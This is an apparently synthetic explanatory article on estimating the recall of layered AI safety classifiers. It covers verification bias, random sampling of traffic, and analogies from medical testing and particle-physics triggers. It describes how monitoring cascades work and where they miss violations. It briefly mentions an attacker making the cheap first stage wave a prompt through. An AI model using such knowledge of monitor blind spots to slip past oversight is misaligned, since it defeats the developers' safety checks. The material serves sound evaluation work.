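# Validating the recall of AI safety classifiers against slower reference review

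## What recall means for a safety classifier, and why it is hard to measure

A safety classifier, or filter, is a fast automated system that flags inputs, outputs or whole conversations as breaking a safety policy. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these filters over their traffic, for example to stop people from getting help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. An item that breaks the policy is a violation. The classifier's recall is the share of all violations that it flags. Physicists call this efficiency, and medical testers call it sensitivity. A filter with a recall of 80% misses one violation in five.

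To check a recall figure like 80%, someone has to find out how many items the classifier missed, and the classifier does not record them. The developer can send items to reference review, a slower and more expensive judgement (by experts, trained reviewers or a stronger model) that serves as the standard for the classifier. It cannot send all traffic, because if reference review were cheap enough for that, the developer would use it as the filter. The developer therefore reviews a small part of the traffic and estimates recall from it, so the estimate depends heavily on which part is reviewed.

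### How a layered filter works

Limited resources affect how filters are built as well as how they are checked. OpenAI and Anthropic both build their filters in layers. A first stage that uses little compute scans everything, a second stage that uses more compute examines what the first passes on, and people see at most a small remainder.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document released with that model in September 2026, describes a monitor of this kind. The monitor covers biological and chemical misuse as one area and cybersecurity misuse as another. In the first tier, fast topical classifiers scan the messages in every conversation. They check only whether the content relates to one of the two areas, so they could well flag a student's question about virus replication. Some are activation classifiers, which use the numerical patterns inside the model as it runs. Others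 are updated versions of the classifiers that OpenAI used with GPT-5.5 and earlier models. If any classifier flags the content, it goes on to the next tier.

The second tier is a specially trained model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It identifies which category in a taxonomy of threats a response falls into, if any, and blocks the response if that category counts as high risk. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a faster safeguard. If activation patterns suggest that the model writing the response may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

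Human review happens at the account level. When an account reaches a set risk threshold, OpenAI may escalate it to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to manual review, which can lead to tighter restrictions or a ban.

The second tier takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, a post about a publicly downloadable relative of the safety reasoner, reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. A good first stage reduces that share. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar cascade, in which a very small classifier (a probe) screens all traffic using computations that the main model has already made, and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reports that this adds roughly 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for its previous system. It also notes that the first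 stage can tolerate more false alarms than a filter that acts alone, because a flag leads to a second look rather than a refusal.

The arithmetic behind the saving is simple. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost per item as

cost = (cost of stage 1) + f × (cost of stage 2),

where f is the fraction of harmless items that the first stage passes on. They leave harmful items out because they assume that these make up a negligible share of real traffic. Suppose the first stage costs a thousandth of the second and passes on 1% of harmless items. The pair then costs 1.1% of what the second stage would cost if it ran on everything.

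What the developer gives up is a second chance at whatever the first stage lets go. In the simple design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, any input that does not reach the second stage counts as harmless. The recall of the whole system is therefore a product:

overall recall = (share of violations that stage 1 passes on) × (share of those that stage 2 catches).

If the first stage passes on 90% of violations and the second catches 95% of what arrives, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 90%. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that an attacker could learn to make the weak model confident that a prompt is safe, so that the prompt never reaches the strong one. Both are reasons to measure the first stage's recall separately, although it is also the hardest to measure.

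### The basic quantities in a worked example

An invented service will serve to make the definitions concrete. It handles 10,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are violations. Its filter flags 5,000 conversations, and 800 of those are violations. Four ratios describe the situation:

- prevalence = violations ÷ all conversations = 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01%
- flag rate = flagged conversations ÷ all conversations = 5,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.05%
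- precision = flagged violations ÷ flagged conversations = 800 ÷ 5,000 = 16%
- recall = flagged violations ÷ all violations = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80%

A precision of 16% means that about five flags in six are false alarms, which may be quite acceptable for a first stage. The 4,200 false alarms give the second stage some extra work, but most of the users affected need never notice. Overall accuracy is useless here, because the filter is right on 99.96% of conversations and a filter that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99%.

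The four ratios hang together in one identity:

recall = precision × flag rate ÷ prevalence.

With the numbers above, recall is 0.16 × 0.0005 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.8. The developer can read the flag rate off its logs and get the precision by reviewing the 5,000 flagged conversations, or a random few hundred of them. Prevalence is harder to measure because it includes the violations that nobody has found.

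Most classifiers score each item and flag those above a threshold, so the developer can also rank the unflagged conversations from most to least suspicious. The violations in the invented service are distributed as follows.

| Conversations, from the highest score down | Number | Violations among them | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 800 | 6 |
| Next most suspicious, unflagged | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |
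| Following, unflagged | 45,000 | 50 | 900 |
| All the rest, unflagged | 9,945,000 | 50 | 199,000 |

Nobody at the service would have this table, of course. It is the truth that the developer is trying to estimate.

### What a recall figure has to specify

The same filter can have very different recalls depending on how the developer counts. The largest differences come from which outcomes the developer counts as "caught".

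Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The filter screens text for planted instructions before the text reaches a language model that can use outside tools, and it can allow the text, refer it to a person, or deny it. The researchers ran it on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of which were labelled malicious. In one configuration, the filter allowed 182 of the malicious texts, referred 3,269 and denied 28. Recall is 94.77% if a referral counts as a catch, but 0.80% if only a denial counts.

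The higher figure is correct, but the filter reached it by sending 68.5% of all the texts to a human. In another configuration, a local language model reviewed some of the referrals and turned 1,492 of them into denials. Recall with referrals included stayed at 94.77%, while recall on denials alone rose to 42.28%. A reader who saw only the first number could not have told the two configurations apart. The researchers had assembled the texts for testing and developed the filter on them, so none of these percentages is an estimate for live traffic, though the gap between the two ways of counting doesn't depend on that.

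"Caught" can be ambiguous in the same way for a monitor like Astra's. It might mean that a topical classifier escalated the conversation, that the safety reasoner blocked the response, or that OpenAI later banned the account. In the invented service, it means that the filter flagged the conversation, whatever happened afterwards.

The policy matters just as much, because it defines the violations. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a classifier that applies whatever written policy its user supplies. When a paragraph of the policy changes, some conversations become violations and others stop being violations, so recall can change even if the developer doesn't modify the classifier. The policy may also depend on who is asking. With Astra, OpenAI restricts help with chained exploit development for users outside its trusted access programme, but vetted security researchers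 can get a more permissive configuration. Whether a request is a violation could therefore depend on which account sent it.

Recall also depends on the unit counted. If a filter flags one of ten violating messages in a conversation, its recall there is 10% by message but 100% by conversation. The unit affects prevalence too. According to *ChatGPT*, a report by the German news outlet heise on OpenAI's figures, about 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages showed signs of a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. Some harm spans several conversations. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI considers a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into a harmful workflow. Recall per conversation would leave that user out, since no single conversation need be a violation. The invented service counts conversations, which is convenient but not obviously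 the best choice.

Recall is also an average over the violations in the traffic, so a filter that catches nearly all blatant requests and half of the subtle ones will have high recall in a month when nearly all violations are blatant. In the audit, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had enlarged their collection by placing existing texts inside fixed templates, and the filter caught malicious texts more often in that form. On the 1,255 distinct texts without templates, recall with referrals included was 85.84%, about nine points below the headline figure. A developer's test results may not carry over to its service for the same reason. OpenAI, for example, tested the Astra monitor on deliberately challenging examples, some of them synthetic, rather than on a random sample of conversations.

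Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces precision, as the table above shows. If the developer lowered it far enough to flag the next 5,000 conversations, recall would rise to 90% and precision would fall to 9%. Flagging another 45,000 would raise recall to 95% and reduce precision to below 2%. Researchers often report a curve of recall against the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Cunningham and colleagues did so for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Even 0.1% is high for a large service. At that rate, the invented filter would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, more than twice the 4,200 it actually flags, so a recall figure read from such a curve would overstate the filter's recall at its actual threshold.

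Finally, a recall figure should be dated, because filters and the tests used to evaluate them can change. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, so a new model comes with a new filter. When it reports evaluations of the model's own responses, it also warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare new scores directly with those in older system cards. A filter's behaviour can also change within a single run. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that their filter's main rule for denials had fired only among the first 48 texts, during a warm-up period that their documentation had omitted. The filter denied twelve malicious texts early on, but only referred them when identical texts appeared later.

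### Why the misses are hard to count

Even after settling all of this, the developer of the invented service would still have to find the 200 misses, or at least estimate their number. The misses are among 9,995,000 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who picked from these at random would read about 50,000, on average, for each miss.

The scarcity also makes recall extremely sensitive to small errors. If there were 800 misses instead of 200, the rate among unflagged conversations would rise from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 12,500. Someone reading through the traffic would see almost no misses in either case, but recall would drop from 80% to 50%. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when it tried to estimate how many conversations with its chatbot involve psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Such conversations are so uncommon, the company wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses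 in sensitive conversations*, that small differences in method can change the reported numbers significantly.

Ranking conversations by score helps a reviewer find only some of the misses. Half of them are in the 5,000 conversations just below the threshold, where a reviewer would find one in every 50 conversations. But another 50 misses are scattered among the many conversations with the lowest scores, where the score doesn't help locate them. A developer that reviews only the conversations its classifier scored relatively high introduces verification bias, the error that arises when the classifier's output influences which items receive reference review.

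Particle physicists face the same problem with a trigger, a fast filter that decides during an experiment which particle collisions to keep. At CMS, one of the big detectors on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, about 30 million collisions happen each second, far too many to store. *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes a trigger with two stages. Custom electronics first use coarse information to make a decision within about 4 microseconds, and let through up to 110,000 events a second. Software then reduces these to a few thousand, running quick checks first and heavy computation only on the events that pass them. An event that fails the first stage is lost for ever (*The terascale tutorial*, 2024). *Efficiency Calculation*, a lesson for users of the physicists' data-analysis software ROOT, explains how this loss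 makes the trigger's efficiency hard to measure. The efficiency for muons (heavy relatives of the electron) is the number of muons that fired the trigger divided by the number of all muons. But the experiment saves only events in which at least one muon fired the trigger, so the count of all muons comes out too low and the efficiency too high. Gligorov and Doglioni (2024), in *Summary of the trigger systems of the Large Hadron Collider experiments*, list calculable efficiencies among the requirements that a trigger must meet. An AI developer is in a slightly better position if it stores the conversations that its filter let pass, because it can go back to them, but it has no record of which ones were violations until it reviews them.

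## Selection bias when the classifier decides what is reviewed

A developer that keeps its unflagged conversations could send any of them to reference review. Most reviews will probably go to flagged conversations all the same, because somebody has to decide what to do about those. OpenAI's manual review for Astra, for instance, starts from accounts that have reached a risk threshold. Such reviews supply labels at no extra cost, and it is tempting to calculate recall from them. The argument against doing so is short:

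1. To calculate recall, the developer has to know how many misses there are.
2. Misses are unflagged by definition.
3. A review queue that the classifier fills contains few unflagged items, or none.
4. The queue therefore holds few of the misses, or none, and can give precision but not recall.

In the invented service, reviewers read all 5,000 flagged conversations and find 800 violations, which gives the correct precision of 16%. But the filter flagged all 800, so its recall among the reviewed conversations is 800 ÷ 800, or 100%. Recall measured this way is 100% for any filter that catches at least one violation.

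*Classifier Performance Estimation with Unbalanced, Partially Labeled Data* (2018) describes an operator who investigates only data that score above a threshold and so cannot tell how many detections the system missed. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) similarly conclude that to measure recall in content moderation, a platform has to find violations among the items it left up.

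Even the precision figure depends on how reviewers choose from the queue. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes this point about medical tests. A test's predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets the definitive examination, but become biased if doctors also consider other information about the patient. If reviewers at the invented service started with the flagged conversations that users had complained about, they would probably find that more than 16% of them were violations.

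### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. They have dealt with it for decades because the examination that settles a diagnosis is often expensive or unpleasant. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they have little information about cancer in men below it.

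Cronin and Vickers illustrate this bias with an invented screening programme in which 500 patients have a scan and some then have a biopsy.

| Scan result | Patients | Patients with a biopsy | Cancers that the biopsies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, and the scan had picked out 50 of them, so its sensitivity (recall) appears to be 91%. That figure is too high because three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so cancers that the scan missed are badly under-represented among the 55. The scan's specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears, appears too low, at 35 ÷ 60, or 58%, because so few of the healthy patients with normal scans had a biopsy.

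Researchers often overlooked the problem. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, and another found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Bias can also arise when every patient gets a definitive examination, but not the same one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a study will overestimate both sensitivity and specificity if it uses a superior reference test for positive results and a different one for negative results. A developer that had experts judge the flagged conversations and a cheaper model judge the unflagged ones would run a similar risk.

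### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that is still in wide use. It follows from the definition of recall. Write V for "the item is a violation". Then

recall = P(flag | V) = P(flag and V) ÷ P(V).

The numerator equals P(V | flag) × P(flag). Since the filter either flags a violation or doesn't, the denominator is that same product plus the matching one for unflagged items:

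recall = P(V | flag) P(flag) ÷ [P(V | flag) P(flag) + P(V | no flag) P(no flag)].

P(flag) is the flag rate and can be read from the logs, so only the two violation rates have to come from reviewed items. In the invented service, the flagged term is 0.16 × 0.0005 = 0.00008, and the unflagged term is the 200 misses divided by 10,000,000, or 0.00002. The two terms sum to 0.0001, so recall is 0.00008 ÷ 0.0001, or 80%.

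In the scan example, biopsies found cancer in 50 of 75 patients with abnormal scans, so all 100 patients with abnormal scans should include about 67 cancers. Biopsies found cancer in 5 of 40 patients with normal scans, so all 400 patients with normal scans should include 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 91%. The uncorrected figures had suggested the reverse, a very sensitive scan with mediocre specificity.

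This correction assumes that the 40 patients were typical of the 400. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) state the condition formally in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*: among people with the same recorded test results, whether someone gets the definitive examination must be independent of whether they have the disease. For a filter, the choice of items for review may depend on the recorded flag, but among items with the same flag, it must not depend on whether the item is a violation. If doctors had picked the 40 because of worrying symptoms, the cancer rate among them would be higher than among the rest, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low.

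The developer can relax the assumption by dividing conversations into bands by their recorded score, estimating the violation rate in each band separately, and combining the results. Whether a conversation is reviewed can then depend on its score as well as its flag. But every band needs some reviews, and the lowest-scoring bands are the most likely to have none.

Day and colleagues ran into this with a prostate cancer study of 403 men. Each man had three screening tests, and the researchers advised a biopsy if any was positive. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, just one had a biopsy, because a separate computer system had detected a lesion on his scan. With only his biopsy result, the formula could only assign cancer to all of the other 220 or to none of them. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to examine a random sample of the people who test negative.

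That removes the bias, but the estimate can still be very unstable. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. With two cancers the corrected sensitivity was 77%, with one it was 87%, and with none it was 100%. They found the same instability in a published study of a test for human papillomavirus, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no misses. A single miss would have reduced that to 70%. In a much larger heart-disease study that found 32 misses, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the corrected sensitivity by only about three percentage points. The stability of the estimate depends more on the number of misses reviewers find than on the number of reviews. At the invented service, a random 5,000 of the unflagged conversations would most likely contain no misses, and the formula would return 100%.

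### Reviewing the conversations just below the threshold

A developer with a limited budget might well prefer to look where misses are more common. Suppose the invented service reviews all 5,000 flagged conversations and the 5,000 with the next highest scores. Reviewers find 800 violations in the first group and 100 in the second. If the developer counts only these violations, recall is 800 ÷ 900, or 89%. True recall is 80%, because the classifier also missed 100 violations further down the ranking that nobody reviewed.

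Now suppose the developer applies the correction for verification bias, treating the second group as typical of all unflagged conversations. The violation rate in that group is 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2%. Across 9,995,000 unflagged conversations, that implies 199,900 misses, so the corrected recall is 800 ÷ 200,700, or 0.4%. This is almost eighty percentage points from the true recall, compared with nine for the uncorrected figure.

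The error comes from a false assumption, not from the formula. The developer chose the second group by score, and the score helps predict violations even among unflagged conversations. The bias can therefore run in either direction, depending on what the developer does with the reviews, and a correction that relies on a false assumption can be much worse than no correction.

The developer could still use these reviews to set an upper bound on recall. They show that at least 900 violations exist, so recall can't be higher than 89%. Agarwal and colleagues rely on the fact that a bound, unlike an estimate, doesn't require the reviewed items to resemble the rest. A biased search for misses loosens the upper bound, but the bound remains valid if the misses are genuine and the developer has counted everything it caught. Reviewing further down the ranking would lower the bound. It is 100% with only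 the flagged conversations, 89% with the next 5,000, and 84% with another 45,000. Lowering it the last four points, to the actual recall of 80%, would require finding 50 misses among the remaining 9,945,000 conversations.

The floor is much less helpful. If the developer assumes nothing about the 9,990,000 conversations it hasn't reviewed, all of them could be violations and recall could be below 0.01%. It might reasonably assume that violations don't become more common as the score falls. The rate among the unreviewed conversations is then at most 2%, so recall is between 0.4% and 89%. That range is too wide to help anyone decide whether the filter is good enough.

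### Selective labels

A similar problem arises when people's decisions, rather than a test, determine which outcomes researchers can see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses judges' bail decisions. Researchers can find out whether a defendant fails to appear in court only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample.

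D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty from his own work for a company that made small loans. The company wanted to use past applications to compare an AI system with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the repayment records showed which was right. When an officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there were no repayment records to check.

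Developers can make this mistake when they replace a filter. Suppose the invented service tests a new filter on its labelled conversations, which are the 5,000 that the old filter flagged. The new filter catches 780 of the 800 violations in that set and 100 of the 200 that the old filter missed. Its recall is 88%, up from 80%, but on the labelled conversations it appears to have lost 20 violations and gained none.

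Human discretion can break the Begg and Greenes assumption. A loan officer may react to something about an applicant that is never recorded, and the assumption then fails even among applicants whose records look the same. The same would happen if moderators picked conversations for review on a hunch. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard adjustments for sample selection often can't solve the problem even when there is no unrecorded information. One reason is that, in the invented service, adjustments have no labels to work with in a score band where nobody has reviewed anything.

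Researchers have responded partly by calculating bounds. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing human decision-makers with an AI system that has never made live decisions. When the data come from a single group of loan officers, the width of the bounds is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the system would have accepted, because those applicants' outcomes could all be good or all bad. Data from more lenient officers narrow the bounds because fewer outcomes are missing.

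A lender can never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but a developer with stored conversations can get the missing labels if it chooses to pay for the review. It can therefore avoid selection bias by choosing at random which unflagged conversations to review.

### Losses between stages

Layered filters produce a version of verification bias that is easier to overlook. In the earlier two-stage filter, the first stage forwards 900 of 1,000 violations to the second, which catches 855, for an overall recall of 85.5%.

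Suppose the developer reviews every conversation that reached the second stage, whether or not that stage flagged it. Reviewers find 900 violations, of which the filter caught 855, and the developer reports a recall of 95%. That figure leaves out the 100 violations that the first stage missed, because they never entered the review queue. The omission is easy to overlook because the queue includes 45 misses, which makes it look much more trustworthy than a queue of only flagged items.

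The 95% correctly measures the second stage's recall on the violations that the first stage passes to it. If the violations that the first stage misses are also harder for the second stage to detect, the second stage by itself would catch less than 95% of all 1,000.

Measured recall can also improve while the filter gets worse. Suppose the developer raises the first stage's threshold to save compute. The first stage now passes on only the 600 most blatant violations, and the second stage catches 594 of them. Measured recall rises to 99%, while overall recall falls to 59.4%. To notice the fall, the developer would have to review some conversations that the first stage dropped.

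### What lawyers believed about a document search

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, reported one of the best-known measurements of recall. They tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company's lawyers needed for its defence in a lawsuit. The documents STAIRS retrieved correspond to the items a safety classifier flags, and the relevant documents it failed to retrieve correspond to the classifier's misses.

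Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case and the software turned them into searches. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They read the results, asked for further searches as often as they liked, and stopped only when they stated in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection and gave them to the lawyers, who didn't know that these were samples rather than results of their own searches.

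For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The lawyers had believed they were getting more than 75% of the relevant documents. They knew the case extremely well, but they had seen only the retrieved documents, about four in five of which were relevant, so they could not have detected the low recall from what they saw. Salton (1986) thought that better weighting of search terms might have improved the results, but still regarded STAIRS as typical of the text search systems then in operation.

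The documents that the searches missed often used different words from the search terms. The paralegals had searched for an "accident", but people involved in it, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, Blair and Maron traced one technical device through five names and spent a week searching before they ran out of time. A relevant document with unexpected vocabulary was harder to find and less likely to prompt the searchers to look for more like it.

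The searchers also lowered recall by adding terms. Some single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers required each document to contain several words, and each extra word acted as another filter stage. Blair and Maron calculated the effect for a five-word search, assuming that the searcher thinks of each word with probability 0.7, that each word appears in a relevant document with probability 0.7, and that all these events are independent. Recall is then 0.7^10, or about 3%.

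Even the 20% is probably too high, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. They did this because, for most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. Their approach resembles reviewing only the items just below a filter's threshold, and they correctly described their results as maximum values for recall. Even with this limited sampling, the study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

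### Hate speech in random samples of posts

More recently, *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) evaluated hate speech classifiers on three sets of Nigerian tweets. The first was held out from the tweets that the researchers had gathered for training, using keywords and a classifier's scores. For the second, they ran ten models over 100 million tweets and had people label 200 of each model's high-scoring tweets, so this set resembled a review queue filled by classifiers. Half of its tweets were hateful. The third was a random sample of 30,000 tweets, of which only 49, or 0.16%, were hateful.

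Average precision was 74% on the holdout set and 82% on the high-scoring set, but 21% on the random sample. Average precision summarises a classifier's precision over all levels of recall, and it depends strongly on prevalence. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others would have a precision of 99% in a set where half the tweets are hateful, but only 11% at a prevalence of 0.16%, with no change in recall. So the drop from 82% to 21% doesn't show that recall fell, and some of it would have occurred even if the hateful tweets in the three sets had been equally easy to detect.

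The selection method clearly affected which hateful tweets the researchers saw. In the random sample, 94% of hateful tweets contained none of the keywords used to gather training data. The share was 71% in the high-scoring set and under 8% in the part of the training data gathered by keyword. The models still ranked in roughly the same order on all three sets, so a selected set may be good enough for choosing between classifiers even if it is a poor measure of their performance in use.

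Because the third sample was random, Tonneau and colleagues could also estimate recall. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 60% of the hateful ones, and reviewing the top 10% would raise that to 76%. About a quarter of the hateful tweets were therefore among the lowest-scoring 90%, like the misses at the bottom of the invented service's ranking.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It took random samples from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled every tweet. Average precision was 9.4% on these samples, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets. Recall was also low, as moderators who reviewed the top-scoring 1% of tweets would find only 20–40% of the hate speech in most languages and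 countries.

*HateDay* also shows how the hateful tweets that were missed differed from those that were caught. The researchers counted a hateful tweet as a miss if its score was outside the top 1%. Hate about politics was over-represented among the misses in 10 of the 12 samples, while hate about religion was under-represented in 10. The misses also included more tweets on which the three labellers had disagreed. A developer that studied only the hate speech its classifier caught would therefore misjudge what it was missing, and might conclude that political hate was rarer than it is.

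In both studies, Twitter may have deleted some hateful tweets before the researchers collected them, acting as a first filter that nobody could inspect. The effect is probably small for *HateDay*, which collected tweets ten minutes after they were posted. The recall figures also depend on very few hateful tweets, 49 in *NaijaHate* and 31 among 20,000 in the Kenyan sample of *HateDay*.

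## Random samples of all traffic and how many reviews they need

Random sampling takes many reviews when violations are rare. The 30,000 random tweets in *NaijaHate* included just 49 hateful ones. Violations are 16 times rarer at the invented service, so 30,000 reviews there would find about three.

### Building an unbiased stream

In an unbiased sample, items are selected for review at random, and every item has a known, non-zero probability of selection. The developer can guarantee this by making the draw before the filter acts. When a conversation starts, the system generates a random number and uses it to mark, for example, one conversation in 1,000 for the sample. It keeps the marked conversations regardless of the filter's output. The invented service would keep about 10,000 conversations this way, and about one would be a violation.

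The system should also log each item's inclusion probability, because the sample can't be reweighted correctly later without it. If the system selects one conversation in 1,000 in the first half of the month and one in 2,000 in the second, each conversation from the second half has to count twice as much. A fixed quota also makes the probabilities unequal, because a system that keeps 100 conversations an hour over-represents the quiet hours.

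Reviewers should not see the filter's verdict. Someone who knows that the filter flagged a conversation may be more likely to find a violation in it, which would raise measured recall. Blair and Maron took the same precaution with their lawyers. It is also better to mix flagged and unflagged conversations, because reviewers who receive the unflagged ones in a separate batch will soon expect to find nothing.

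Because the draw doesn't depend on any filter, the developer can reuse the same reviewed sample to test a replacement filter or to study one region or product. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year and reuses its samples in this way. Each day it draws one probability sample from all views of content on a platform, and a language model labels the items. Staff use the labeled sample to estimate prevalence by country, age of content and other categories. The system measures prevalence, not recall, and it gives riskier items a higher chance of selection, so staff must weight the results.

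### Zero-bias and minimum-bias data in physics

Particle physicists have long kept streams of this kind. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons circulate in opposite directions, and a detector can record an event whenever two bunches cross. Zero-bias data are events that the detector saves only because a crossing occurred. *Design and FPGA Implementation of WOMBAT* (2025) ran a proposed trigger for the CMS detector on such data to test how often it would fire in realistic conditions. CMS also trains triggers on zero-bias data. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that one trigger, which looks for unusual events, was trained on these data alone, so its training assumed nothing about what a new particle would look like.

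Physicists use prescaling to save a small random share of events. A trigger with a prescale of N has a 1/N chance of being active in any event, so each event it saves represents N events. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) describes how ATLAS, another large detector at the collider, uses prescales. In 2015–2018, about 15% of the final trigger stage's bandwidth went to support triggers, which mostly run with prescales and are used to measure efficiency, estimate backgrounds and monitor the detector.

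The ATLAS zero-bias trigger saves about 10 events a second. It fires exactly one turn of the ring after another trigger detects an energetic signal, so the choice of crossing doesn't depend on what happens in that crossing. Bunches that produce more collisions are still sampled proportionally more often, whereas picking crossings purely at random would give quiet and busy bunches equal weight. An AI developer gets the right proportions by sampling conversations instead of moments in time.

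A random sample of all traffic contains few interesting events. *A Bottom Line for the LHC Data by Leveraging Pileup* (2016) estimates that, in the best scenarios for the upgraded collider, randomly recorded (zero-bias) data would effectively capture one in every 4,000 to 6,000 collisions. These data would contain more events of a given kind than the normal trigger collects only if the trigger's efficiency for those events were below about 0.02–0.03%. Similarly, a developer that reviews a random one in 1,000 conversations will find fewer violations than with any filter whose recall is above 0.1%.

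When collisions are sparse, most randomly selected bunch crossings are empty. Physicists can avoid saving these with a minimum-bias trigger, which requires slight activity in the detector. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) explains that a correctly built random trigger gives an unbiased sample, while a minimum-bias trigger depends on the output of some detector component. The selection is slight, and *Collective long-range particle correlations in proton-proton and proton-nucleus collisions at the LHC* (2017) reports efficiencies of about 96–99% for several minimum-bias triggers at CMS.

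However, diffractive collisions, which typically leave fewer particle tracks, are overrepresented among the missing few per cent. *Minimum Bias and Underlying Event Studies at ATLAS and CMS* (2009) found much lower efficiencies for these collisions. At ATLAS, some of the losses occurred because two modules of the minimum-bias detector were out of action and the detector covered only part of the region in which ATLAS tracks particles. Physicists measured these losses using data from a random trigger.

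If an AI developer sampled all traffic except conversations that look obviously harmless, such as those shorter than 20 words, it would have a minimum-bias sample. Suppose this rule excludes 30 of the 1,000 violations at the invented service, and the filter misses all 30. Recall among the remaining conversations is 800 ÷ 970, or 82%, compared with 80% for all traffic. The error is small, but the developer could discover it only by sampling some short conversations.

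### What can go missing from the stream

Even a properly random sample can include only conversations that still exist and that the developer may use. Users delete conversations, and developers remove old ones. If the developer erases the conversations of accounts it bans, it will mostly lose violations that the filter caught. If 400 of the 800 flagged violations were erased before the sample was drawn, measured recall would drop from 80% to 67% (400 ÷ 600). The developer can avoid this by copying sampled conversations as they arrive, where privacy rules allow it.

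Blocked outputs are harder to handle because, if the filter stops the model before it answers, reviewers have a request but no response to judge. Suppose the policy concerns responses, and reviewers mark 200 of the 800 flagged violations as harmless because no answer appeared. Measured recall is then 600 ÷ 800, or 75%. The developer could define violations by the request alone, but this changes what recall means. It could also let the model finish its answers in sampled conversations without showing them to the user, but it would then be deliberately producing text that its policy forbids.

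Some customers may have contracts that forbid the developer to store or read their conversations. Those conversations have no chance of being sampled, so no weighting can correct for their absence. Suppose they contain 300 of the 1,000 violations, and the filter catches 150 of those 300 and 650 of the other 700. Recall across all traffic is then 80%, but even a perfect sample of the reviewable traffic would put it at 93%. The developer should describe this as recall on reviewable traffic and say how much traffic it leaves out.

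Conversations on which the filter crashes or times out also belong in the sample. They could well be unusual, for instance extremely long. ATLAS has "debug" streams for events on which its trigger could not reach a decision, and physicists analyse and recover these separately.

### Two designs and their estimators

The simplest design is a simple random sample of all traffic, in which every conversation has the same inclusion probability. The weights then cancel, and the estimate is

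recall ≈ a ÷ (a + b),

where a is the number of flagged violations in the sample and b is the number of unflagged ones.

Alternatively, the developer can review every flagged item and a random sample of unflagged ones, and apply the Begg and Greenes correction. If F is the number of violations among the flagged items, U is the number of unflagged items, n is how many of those it reviews, and m is how many misses it finds, then

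recall ≈ F ÷ (F + U × m ÷ n).

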